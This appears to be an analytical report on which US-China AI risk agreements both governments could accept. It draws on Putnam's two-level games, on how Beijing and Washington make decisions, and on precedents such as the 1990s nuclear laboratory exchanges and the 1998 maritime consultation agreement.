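# Designing US-China proposals on AI risk that both governments could accept

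## What "politically possible" means between two different political systems

The United States and China build the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. Their governments compete over the technology, but since 2024 they have also talked about its dangers. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, then not again for two years. In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to open a new dialogue. In September, at the White House, the two governments added an AI incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" (SI) for what China and most other countries call artificial intelligence. The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By November he also expected the two sides to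 share how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

A proposal is politically possible, as the term is used here, if both governments could accept it, carry it out with institutions they already have, and keep to it when relations worsen. Much of the debate about what the two governments should do next concerns whether a given measure would make AI safer, but a sound measure can still fail if either government is unable to adopt it.

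Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between government officials and are the only kind that can commit a government. Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both groups.

### Two-level games and win-sets

The standard tool for judging what two governments could accept comes from *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), which examined the 1978 Bonn summit. There, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. The governments kept nearly all of these promises. Putnam found that inside each government a faction already wanted the policy that the other governments were demanding, but had been losing the argument at home until the summit gave it a way to win.

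From this, Putnam developed the idea of a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with foreigners at one table (Level I) and with people at home at another (Level II), and a move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other. Putnam uses "ratification" broadly to mean the approval a negotiator needs at home, whether that is a vote in the US Senate or the willingness of a ministry or labour union to go along with what the leaders signed. This definition also covers countries that are not democracies, so the idea can be applied to China. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty.

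A side's win-set is the set of all agreements that its negotiators could get accepted at home in a yes-or-no decision. The decision has to be yes or no because any change that one side makes at home reopens the talks abroad. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating over how much each will tell the other about dangerous behaviour in its AI models, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (full access to models and test records), with the same level for both. A's legislature would reject anything below 2 as empty and anything above 6 as a giveaway of company secrets. B can accept anything up to 4, but its security services would object to more. The two can therefore agree only on a level from 2 to 4. If A's negotiator can show that his legislature will insist on at least 3, the range shrinks to between 3 and 4, which suits A. A narrower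 win-set, the range of deals a country can accept at home, can thus strengthen its bargaining position, but if A's minimum rose above 4, no deal would be possible.

Now B's trade ministry asks for relief from A's export controls on advanced chips as part of the same package. A's legislators dislike selling chips to a rival and want more disclosure in return, so their minimum rises from 2 to 5. B's maximum stays at 4, because the security services set it and gain nothing from the chips.

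| Invented case | A accepts | B accepts | Open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | 2 to 6 | 0 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Disclosure tied to chip relief | 5 to 6 | 0 to 4 | nothing |
| The same, if chip relief persuades B's security services to go to 6 | 5 to 6 | 0 to 6 | 5 to 6 |

A deal at 3, which both countries would have signed, is no longer possible. The last row is included because linkage can also rescue a negotiation. It did so at Bonn, through what Putnam calls synergistic linkage, where a foreign concession makes available an option that nobody at home could have supplied. Whether this works depends on whether the people who gain from the added item are the ones who were blocking the original one. There is reason to doubt that they are in the case of AI talks and chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that keeping chip exports in separate meetings might improve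 the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Putnam also argues that the less people at home lose without an agreement, the smaller the win-set, and that people in large, self-sufficient countries tend to lose little. A serious AI accident might change that calculation. He distinguishes cheating from involuntary defection, where a government promises in good faith and then cannot deliver. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. The other government may find it hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

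In its simple form, the model assumes a negotiator who wants an agreement, but a government may want talks in order to look responsible or to learn what the other side knows. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archives from the Vietnam talks to challenge the theory as a whole. *The U.S. China Trade Negotiation* (2020) points out that two-level analysis helps to predict the politics of a negotiation but draws attention away from whether anyone will observe or enforce the obligations afterwards. Win-sets describe which deals each side could accept, while carrying out a deal and keeping to it depend on how each state works.

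### What Western drafts take for granted, and how Beijing decides

People who draft proposals in Washington, London or Brussels tend to write in the institutions they know. Five of these institutional assumptions matter most for AI:

- Each country has, or could set up, regulators and auditors who are independent of its political leadership.
- Disclosure makes a rivalry more stable.
- A binding treaty is the firmest promise a state can make.
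- Officials hold delegated authority, so that the person who answers the hotline may act on the call.
- AI safety is a technical matter, separable from the security of the political order.

China's regulators use their powers, but they are not independent of the Communist Party. Under Xi, the Party has moved decisions from government bodies into its own organs, such as leading small groups and commissions, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022). Sun (2022), in *Statement before the U.S.-China Economic & Security Review Commission*, quotes Xi's reasoning from a Chinese text that foreign policy expresses the nation's will, so the Party's Central Committee must control it. AI regulation is also tied to the Party. The Cyberspace Administration of China approves generative AI services for the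 market, and its head is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes. China's nearest thing to a national AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing bodies, several of which test models, though the network itself does not. A clause about "each side's independent auditor" would therefore have no Chinese body to apply to, but a clause naming a particular laboratory might.

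Unlike Washington, Beijing starts treaty-making with agreement between leaders, then moves to principles and leaves mechanisms for later. When the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the new dialogue in May 2026, its spokesman Guo Jiakun began with what "the two heads of state" had agreed, while Bessent talked of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September, Guo described the dialogue as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity and asked for a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Such language, which American readers may skip as padding, probably gives Chinese officials the authorisation to proceed, because their job is to carry out what the top leaders have decided.

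Leaders' consensus also used to mean consensus among China's own leaders. Brookings' *Chinese National Security Decision Making Processes and Challenges* described a system in which strategic decisions required agreement among the top leaders. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin called two enlarged meetings of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost body, and brought in ministries, Party departments and retired officials to settle policy towards the United States. Sun argues that Xi has replaced this with "decision by one authority" (定于一尊). She cites a 2021 *People's Daily* article in which Yang Jiechi, then China's senior diplomat, credited the country's foreign policy to Xi's personal command, and she finds it hard to imagine a Standing Committee member challenging him.

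Xi Jinping's power to approve a deal alone widens China's win-set, but less than it might seem. *Beyond China's Black Box* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, agrees that interest groups now have less influence and that Xi has less need to bargain with them. But every important decision then waits for his attention, and CNAS tells American officials to expect policy that drifts and then shifts fast, along with uncoordinated acts such as the 2023 balloon flight over the United States. Approving an agreement also doesn't ensure that it is carried out. The foreign ministry can agree to broad principles on AI, but according to Asia Society it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the planning commission, the police or the cyberspace regulator.

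Chinese diplomats cannot direct the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Central Military Commission, the Party's top military body, chaired by Xi. A diplomat's signature therefore gives no officer permission to act. Some authority is delegated in the Chinese system. Sun describes senior foreign affairs officials settling procedural questions themselves and sending only the hard ones up. But less is delegated as the stakes rise, which is when a crisis line matters. RAND (2026) describes several ways the PLA might develop. In one, the Party's insistence on political control and the PLA's own resistance to delegation keep decisions slow and inflexible. In another, some units exceed their authority and a crisis becomes harder to control. Either would make a channel that depends on a duty officer's judgement less reliable.

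The belief that disclosure reduces tension has official support in Washington, where Bessent has called greater transparency between the two AI powers important (Infostart, *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre*, 2026). Some evidence supports him. *Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking* (Burdette, Mei and colleagues, 2026) recalls that in October 2020 Chinese officials came to fear an American attack that nobody in Washington was planning, and senior US officials had to reassure them. Disclosing intentions helped in that case, but disclosing capabilities can show a stronger rival which weaknesses to exploit, as Chinese officials have long argued about nuclear arsenals. The Central National Security Commission, a Party body that Xi created, would presumably also oversee any such disclosure. According to Sun, its job is to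 examine every issue in terms of security, which leaves little room for compromise.

China's record on separating AI safety from political security is mixed. CNAS finds that the leadership ranks regime security above other concerns, and that this complicates Chinese agencies' dealings with foreign ones. The body that reviews AI models for safety also reviews them for political content. But China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, grades risks and covers cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, as well as loss of control over AI systems. A drafter who uses those categories can discuss safety in terms Chinese officials have already approved, without addressing censorship.

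This evidence calls for caution because much of it is American analysis of a closed system, and some of it is testimony to a commission that Congress set up to monitor China. CNAS itself says outsiders do not know how information flows to Xi or how he deals with his advisers. Scholars also disagree on how much the decision-making process matters. Jost, in *Chinese Foreign Policy Decisionmaking*, contrasts "pass-through" models, in which the process adds little to the outcome, with models in which it shapes the outcome. If the pass-through models are right, a drafter should worry less about which ministry signs and more about what Xi wants.

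### How Washington makes and keeps a promise

The same five assumptions fit Washington less well than they might seem to. The Constitution, for example, requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so thirty-four senators can block one. Putnam argued that the separation of powers gives the United States a smaller win-set (the range of agreements that could win domestic approval) than many other countries have. American negotiators use this as leverage, as when they told Panama during the canal talks that "it must pass sixty-seven senators", but the same constraint makes other countries wary of signing.

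Presidents mostly avoid the problem by using executive agreements and political statements, which need no Senate vote but which the next president can undo alone. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement that way, and Trump has withdrawn from it twice. The 2024 Geneva channel on AI did not outlast the Biden administration, and neither did the State Department post whose holder had helped to lead the American side. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing. Diplomats and White House generalists ran the talks, and no institution with technical capacity or authority over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, had a stake in continuing them. That account may understate the role of politics in the transition, but it does explain why nobody inside the bureaucracy revived the channel.

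It is hard to say who would have a stake now. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, and the American agencies illustrate it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the government's deepest experience of testing frontier models, but it cannot license or block one, and companies work with it voluntarily. The Office of the National Cyber Director has sought to lead on frontier models, but its mandate was built around network defence. The National Security Agency has far more influence than either, but an intelligence agency is an odd choice for a first meeting with the Chinese. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has run classified tests of one company's models since 2024. Bessent has the president's confidence but a small staff.

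American practice also doesn't fit the idea that safety is a technical matter experts can settle in the open. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked for the AI company Anthropic. In June an executive order set up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of new models, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the order took effect. When Chinese researchers say that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, officials in Washington easily take this as a request for American technology.

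Congress can narrow a promise in other ways besides the treaty vote. It controls the money for any agency that would do the work, and it can restrict a programme by statute after officials have signed it, as it did with contacts between nuclear laboratories at the end of the 1990s. Some in Washington also oppose signing in principle. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but warns that they can drift into binding limits that hurt whichever side honours them. Others reach a similar conclusion with less suspicion. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", with modest goals and no expectation that the two countries move in lockstep. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* finds a precedent in the 2024 statement that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for that restraint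 and did not make it conditional on the other's actions. They negotiated only when and where to announce it. A parallel statement does not have to go through a Senate vote or China's treaty law, but neither side can enforce it.

### Interests or culture?

A sceptic could accept every detail about Party commissions and still argue that China's positions come from its interests, not its political system. On this view, China resists disclosure because it is behind, likes broad principles because they commit it to nothing, and asks about chips because it wants chips. If the United States were behind, American diplomats would resist disclosure too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, describes the competition in similar terms in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says the Americans lead and the Chinese are close enough to believe they can catch up, which complicates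 any cooperation. Chinese experts also argue from interests. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition without relying on any special Chinese way of thinking.

Even the habit of putting principles first has a tactical reading. Harris Sliwoski's *Negotiating with Chinese Companies*, a law firm's guide, summarises the political scientist Lucian Pye: early agreement on principles makes concessions easier to extract once the details come up, lets one side insist that all later talk serve the agreed goals, and supplies grounds for a charge of bad faith. Any negotiator anywhere could want those things. (The guide is about business deals, so it carries over to diplomacy only loosely.)

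The evidence for the cultural explanation is thin. Columbia Business School's *Why US and China See Negotiations Differently* draws on ten years of classroom exercises between mock American and Chinese teams, and offers an informed guess that clashing norms helped to break up a round of trade talks, "in addition to differences on substance". Council on Geostrategy's *Negotiating with Chinese* says that the Party rewards loyalty and obedience and considers imagination dangerous. If so, Chinese negotiators are responding to their employer's incentives, which would be an institutional explanation rather than a cultural one. Institutions are a more serious rival than culture to the explanation based on interests.

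Several kinds of evidence would help show whether China's positions come from its interests, culture or institutions. Pressing for inspection and precise rules in fields where China is ahead would point to interests, while avoiding both even there would point to culture or institutions. A shift in China's position would also point to interests if the gap in AI closed while the Party's way of making decisions stayed the same. A long delay over a measure that takes no advantage from either side, such as naming a contact person, suggests that nobody had the authority to agree. Comparisons with other countries would test the cultural explanation in particular. The Soviet Union also refused on-site inspection for decades, which Chinese tradition cannot explain. The best evidence would be internal records of the kind Milne used for 1968, but those are closed for Xi's China.

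If a government refuses a proposal because of its interests, drafters have to change the terms, since better wording will not help. If the obstacle is institutional, the government may accept the same terms with a different signatory, a different order of steps, or a text that opens with principles.

### Four questions for every case

Past dialogues between the two countries have failed in several ways. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recalls talks that China suspended after a political quarrel, a defence line on which the PLA did not take the call, and a promise that sounded good and that nobody could enforce. Those failures, together with the three parts of the definition of politically possible, suggest what to ask of any agreement, old or proposed:

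1. **What did each side want?** The answer gives a rough outline of the two win-sets. It should include what each government wanted from the talks themselves, and any outside issue, such as chips or Taiwan, that somebody tied to them.
2. **Who could carry it out?** The people who signed may not command the people who must act. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that before an incident channel can work each government needs rules that make its own companies report incidents, and probably technical staff to handle the reports.
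3. **What had to be disclosed?** Intentions, procedures, capabilities and failures carry different risks for whoever reveals them, and the weaker side usually has more to lose.
4. **What happened when relations soured?** A measure that works only in good years offers little protection in a crisis. Here it matters whether a government broke its word or found that it could not keep it.

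## Nuclear laboratory exchanges, 1994 to 1999, and the limits Congress set afterwards

For about four years in the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons designers worked together on locks, alarms and inventories for nuclear material. A scandal in Washington ended the work in 1999, and nothing comparable has replaced it.

### How the laboratories found each other

The usual account begins in July 1994, when Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, wrote to the Energy Department asking it to connect its three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) with their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998) gives this account in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, written while she was managing Sandia's China projects. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, gives the Chinese side more of the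 credit. According to Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, Einhorn's letter authorised something that a Chinese physicist had been working towards since 1978.

That physicist, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, had close ties to China's bomb programme, though few people even in China knew it. He visited Los Alamos in 1978 and then repeatedly invited people from the lab to China. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, became the first Westerner to see the Lop Nur test site, and a group from the lab followed in 1990. In February 1994 Yang brought over General Qian Shaojun, from the military commission that supervised the weapons programme, and Hu Side, who was about to take charge of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. Hecker then sent the Energy Department a paper arguing for cooperation. Einhorn's letter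 came about two months later.

Hecker was thinking of Russia. The Soviet Union had fallen apart just over two years earlier, and American laboratories were helping Russian ones keep plutonium and enriched uranium from going missing. Chinese officials had said that their own controls resembled the Soviet ones. According to *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Busch, 2002), Chinese officials also reportedly told American officials that during the 1989 Tiananmen protests the leadership had feared a split in the army that could leave it without control of the nuclear arsenal.

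### What the laboratories exchanged

The programme dealt mainly with material protection, control and accounting. Fences, guards and alarms keep outsiders away from plutonium and highly enriched uranium, while regular measurement of the stock shows whether an insider has taken any. China relied on guards, and its facilities kept paper ledgers until the late 1980s. Its regulations of 1987 and 1990 largely matched international standards, but Busch found that enforcement was lax and thought China might not have a precise inventory of its material.

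Scientists from the two countries began comparing practices in 1995, and in 1997 Sandia taught a two-week course in Beijing on how to design protection for a nuclear site. They then built a model facility at the China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE), a civilian institute outside Beijing, by fitting out a vault-type room that held real nuclear material. China supplied the building, the security fence and the instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it. The United States supplied most of the rest, including motion detectors, hand-shape readers, radiation detectors at the doors, a bar-code inventory and tamper-resistant seals. The room opened in the summer of 1998 (Busch gives July, Hecker June), and Chinese officials and managers could see the parts working as one system.

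Other projects were smaller. Modellers from both countries compared methods for tracing airborne radioactive material back to its source, which helps in policing a nuclear test ban. In August 1997 eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan, to attend a workshop on how American weapons laboratories advise their government on export controls. One CAEP representative concluded that in China too "the government has to listen to us". Prindle reported that the American embassy valued the workshop as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry. Each country paid its own way, whereas in Russia the United States was paying for much of the work.

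The exchanges may not have improved security much. The model room protected one vault, and its real purpose was to persuade Chinese officials to install similar systems elsewhere. The programme stopped before the laboratories could carry out their plans to do that.

### Permissive action links

China's weapons scientists had once asked for permissive action links, which are coded switches inside nuclear weapons that block arming until someone enters the right code. They prevent a thief, or an officer acting without orders, from setting off a weapon in their possession. Designers bury the switch deep in the weapon so that nobody can simply wire around it.

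The record of the Chinese request is thin. Agnew said in an oral history interview that his hosts at Lop Nur asked for help with the technology and that he carried the request to Washington. He said Energy Department officials refused because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Hecker repeats this account and adds that Chinese scientists were still showing interest in weapon safety in 1994, but he cites no American or Chinese government document about the request. The stated reason for the refusal is also odd, because the treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help states without nuclear weapons acquire them, and China counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, having tested a bomb in 1964. American secrecy law on weapon design would have been a stronger reason to refuse. Agnew thought the refusal short-sighted, and by 1994 his old laboratory suspected that Russia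 might have helped China instead.

There were stronger arguments for refusing than the treaty. Explaining such a lock properly means discussing the circuits that arm the weapon, which reveals something about its design. Chinese officers using an American lock might also wonder whether Americans could jam it. And making a weapon safer can make it more usable. As far as Hecker's group could tell, China in 1994 kept its warheads safe mainly through strict handling rules, which are slow to follow. A government that trusts its locks can put warheads on missiles and leave them with crews in the field, ready to fire.

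China's last nuclear tests show how hard it is to separate safety from capability. CAEP's scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer, and in July 1996 they did demonstrate a warhead with an explosive that is much less likely to go off by accident. But Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard who has written a history of the programme, says the same series produced smaller and lighter warheads, a step towards fitting several on one missile. One of those tests took place during the week Hecker's delegation spent at CAEP, and he did not know of it at the time.

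The argument for sharing is that an accidental or unauthorised launch could kill Americans, regardless of how the lock affected China's forces. This argument is strongest when one side can explain a procedure or principle without revealing the design. The same distinction matters for sharing methods of testing AI models. The exchange programme avoided the dilemma by leaving weapons out. Hecker had proposed including weapon safety, but the State Department limited the initial work to nonproliferation and safeguarding material.

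### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information on the W88, a modern American submarine-launched warhead. Cox's committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

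The committee issued its classified report in January 1999, and in March the *New York Times* ran a long story about a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a Chinese American scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They held him in solitary confinement until he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. (Hecker, no friend of the investigation, nonetheless calls Lee's security violations egregious.)

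The uproar confused the question of whether China had spied with the question of whether the exchange had helped it do so. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah judged in April 1999 that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and had probably sped up its work as a result, though more likely by guiding its own designs than by copying American ones. According to Busch, the exchange programme was cleared of any involvement. Marco Di Capua's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* rejected the committee's suggestion of uncontrolled contacts and said that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. It appeared in a Stanford critique of the Cox report by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999). These critics were not neutral, since Wolfgang Panofsky had spent decades building scientific ties with China. But the Jeremiah panel,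 which had no such stake, also saw possible value in the contacts and asked for a separate assessment of them.

Hardly anyone in Washington followed that advice. Agencies and members of Congress discouraged contact, and China broke off all dealings with the Energy Department's laboratories. Later in 1999, Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to halt visits to the weapons laboratories by citizens of "sensitive" countries, including China, until officials certified that better safeguards were in place.

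### Why the civilian work survived

Both sides later tried to resume the exchange. In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to restart it, but General Qian required a senior American official to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear security arm, favoured resuming and made several attempts in 2005 and 2006. He could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because too many of its officials believed the Cox report. Qian would not drop his condition. Chinese media had spread the claim that the country's bomb-makers depended on stolen American secrets, and Hu said that the founders of the programme felt disgraced even in front of their families. The Obama administration did not provide the statement either, although Obama had said as a candidate that he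 supported resuming the exchanges.

The sentence would not have required either government to give up any technology. The long delay over it was due more to reputation than to a lack of authority. Qian and the Bush officials would each have lost standing with audiences at home if they had appeared to be wrong about 1999.

Civilian agencies had no such dispute and continued to cooperate, though their Chinese members had instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab". In 2005 the two countries held another demonstration of nuclear security equipment at CIAE. Brooks told reporters that, to the best of his knowledge, it was the first of its kind in China, according to UPI's *U.S. Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). The two countries had held one in 1998, so either he meant something narrower or his department had forgotten it. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped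 improve protection at eleven facilities holding radioactive material.

The largest result was a national training centre for nuclear security. Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama announced it at a summit in Washington in 2010, and their governments signed a memorandum in January 2011. Construction began in October 2013, and the centre opened in Beijing's Fangshan district on 18 March 2016. Zhang, in *Continuing and Expanding U.S.-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*, noted that staff from military facilities also took part in the civilian cooperation, and that the agency running the centre is responsible for both military and civilian material. He inferred that good practice would spread to the military side. Hecker believes it did, but concedes that Americans cannot be sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

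A second project converted small research reactors that China had built at home and abroad. They ran on uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, which is usable in weapons. Each core held roughly one kilogram, less than a bomb needs but still worth stealing. Engineers from CIAE and Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, working with the International Atomic Energy Agency, developed a replacement fuel enriched to about 13 per cent. China converted its own prototype first, in 2016. Ghana's reactor followed in 2017, and its kilogram of highly enriched uranium went back to China that August. Nigeria's followed in 2018, and a similar amount left for China that December. Zhang called such work "very important for building trust" in a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund about American and Chinese nuclear scientists drawing closer again during the trade disputes.

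These projects had advantages that the weapons laboratory exchanges lacked. Their Chinese partner was a civilian agency that had not been involved in a spy scandal, and two presidents had endorsed the training centre. China took part in the reactor conversions as an equal because it was the designer and supplier. The projects did not require anyone to reveal anything about a warhead or to agree on what had happened in the 1990s.

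The civilian exchanges also survived partly because they dealt with the lesser danger. China's military holds all of the country's nuclear weapons and the largest stocks of weapon-usable material, as Zhang pointed out in 2014. He proposed restarting the laboratory programme with its less sensitive activities. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) covered the idea, but nothing came of it. A history from AFSA, the American diplomats' association, describes nuclear engagement since 1972 as steady apart from "short episodes of friction". That description fits the civilian record better than the military one, because military exchanges have been broken off for more than 25 years.

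### Later limits in Washington and Beijing

Congress has since restricted contact in other fields. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a clause to a spending bill. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from using federal money to work bilaterally with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it. Congress has kept renewing the clause, but later allowed NASA to go ahead if it first certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of leaking sensitive technology and involves no official implicated in human rights abuses. NASA used this exception in 2019 to exchange data about a Chinese landing on the far side of the Moon.

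Officials may also go further than such a law requires, because refusing a meeting is much safer for them than approving one and risking a hearing in Congress. In 2013, for example, a NASA centre turned Chinese researchers away from a conference on distant planets. Wolf wrote that the agency had misread his clause, and NASA then reversed the decision.

Congress used pressure instead of statute to influence the US-China science and technology agreement. The two governments signed it in January 1979 and renewed it roughly every five years. When it came up for renewal in 2023, members of the House select committee on China urged the State Department to let it lapse. The Biden administration agreed to two six-month extensions, and the agreement expired in August 2024. The two governments signed a new version on 13 December 2024, which runs for five years but covers only basic research between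 government agencies. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, so American and Chinese officials who wanted their laboratories to work together on AI safety would need a separate agreement.

The technical gap that made the 1990s programme attractive has narrowed too. Hecker found primitive facilities at CAEP in 1994. CAEP now has about 23,000 staff and, in his judgement, competes with the American laboratories in most of the tools for maintaining warheads without testing them. American officials therefore have less to offer and more to fear from an exchange, and a recent congressional report accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit its research. The Chinese government also severely restricted foreign travel by its nuclear specialists after 2013, so Stanford University had to hold most of its workshops with them in China.

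### The four questions

Washington wanted the laboratory exchange to bring safer nuclear material and help with the test ban, while CAEP wanted basic science. Hu told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on protecting material and related tasks, so the subject both sides could agree on mattered little to most of the institution. Russia offered CAEP more of what it wanted. According to Hecker's reading of Russian sources, Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, mostly on weapons-related science and hardly at all on security. This suggests that China's political system can accept contact between weapons laboratories when the subject suits it.

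In 1994 Yang advised Hecker that he could deal with CAEP directly if he came as a scientist but would have to go through the military commission in Beijing if he came as an official, with "no mixing" of the two. CAEP's director could approve foreign visits himself as long as no foreign official was involved. The Americans kept their officials out of the meetings but set up an oversight group from six agencies, and Los Alamos scientists complained that it controlled too much. The unofficial format coped well with the reorganisation of China's government that began in late 1997, and the laboratories kept working throughout. *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control* (Hsu, 1999) described the reorganisation while it was still under way. Even under this format, the institute that had run China's nuclear tests could not join without the commission's permission, which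 it still lacked in June 1998.

China was more willing than the United States to show its nuclear test site, although the weaker side would be expected to hide more. It showed Americans the site in 1990 even though three of the five visitors had links to intelligence work. When Chinese scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994, the Energy Department refused. But while China let visitors see buildings, it withheld numbers that would let an outsider calculate a capability. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both sides record the tremors from mining blasts, so that monitors could tell the blasts apart from nuclear tests. The Chinese test institute declined because the data might reveal how powerful its past explosions had been.

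The exchange continued even when relations between the two governments worsened. The Tiananmen crackdown delayed one Los Alamos visit by a year. In January 1996, between two rounds of Chinese missile tests near Taiwan, American scientists attended a workshop with Chinese warhead designers. A domestic scandal ended the programme, although neither government had broken a promise to the other. The later failure to revive it was closer to what Putnam calls involuntary defection, because Brooks and Hu both wanted to resume but neither could get the necessary wording approved at home.

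## Rules for ships and aircraft: the 1998 maritime agreement and the 2014 memoranda

Since 1998, American and Chinese officers have met to discuss how their ships and aircraft should behave when they encounter each other off China's coast. The talks have outlasted a fatal collision and several freezes in relations. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose them as a model for talks on AI, though it is much less clear whether the military talks have made encounters safer.

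### An agreement to hold meetings

William Cohen, the US defence secretary, and General Chi Haotian, China's defence minister, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The Department of Defense's text, *Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, has nine short articles, most of them about meetings. The two countries take turns hosting an annual meeting of two or three days. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which also includes officers who serve at sea and civilians from the defence and foreign ministries. Working groups of specialists study particular topics and report to the annual meeting. Either side may request a special meeting about a specific concern, but the other must agree to it.

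Both sides must accept every agenda item. The agreement suggests discussing search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, how to interpret the nautical rules of the road, and how to avoid accidents. The heads of delegation sign a summary that outsiders may see, and everything else stays confidential.

The 1998 agreement has no rules for how captains or pilots should act. It sets no minimum distance, no duty to report an incident and no penalty. Even the duty to meet is weak. The two ministries "shall encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" the consultations, each side's attendance depends on its budget, and a side that cannot take part only has to say so in writing. Either government can leave the agreement with three months' notice.

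The participants at least come from the forces that meet at sea. CNN (2024) reported that 18 PLA officers and 18 Americans attended a session in Honolulu in April 2024, and that the Americans came from Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet and Pacific Air Forces. This is an advantage over the foreign ministry channels described earlier, whose diplomats have no authority over the PLA. But these officers presumably cannot settle the larger questions. A Chinese naval delegation can take a complaint home, but it does not decide how aggressively fighters should intercept American aircraft, and the American officers do not decide how many surveillance flights Washington orders.

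### Safe encounters or fewer flights

The United States regularly sends reconnaissance aircraft and survey ships into China's exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, but keeps them outside its territorial sea, which extends 12. Washington holds that foreign militaries may operate freely in such a zone. Beijing regards the missions as spying that threatens its security and says a coastal state may object to them. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* describes the 1998 agreement as one of several American responses to this dispute, along with diplomatic protests and continued operations in the zone. The agreement refers to forces "operating in accordance with international law", wording that both governments could accept because each believes the law supports its position.

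The two militaries therefore want different things from a meeting about safety. American officers want Chinese pilots to keep their distance from American aircraft, while Chinese officers want those aircraft to stay away altogether. China can honestly call its demand a safety measure, since ending the flights would end the risk of collision. But the United States would give up its legal argument and a source of intelligence if it accepted. Rules that make interceptions safer also have a drawback for China, because they make surveillance less risky for the country doing it.

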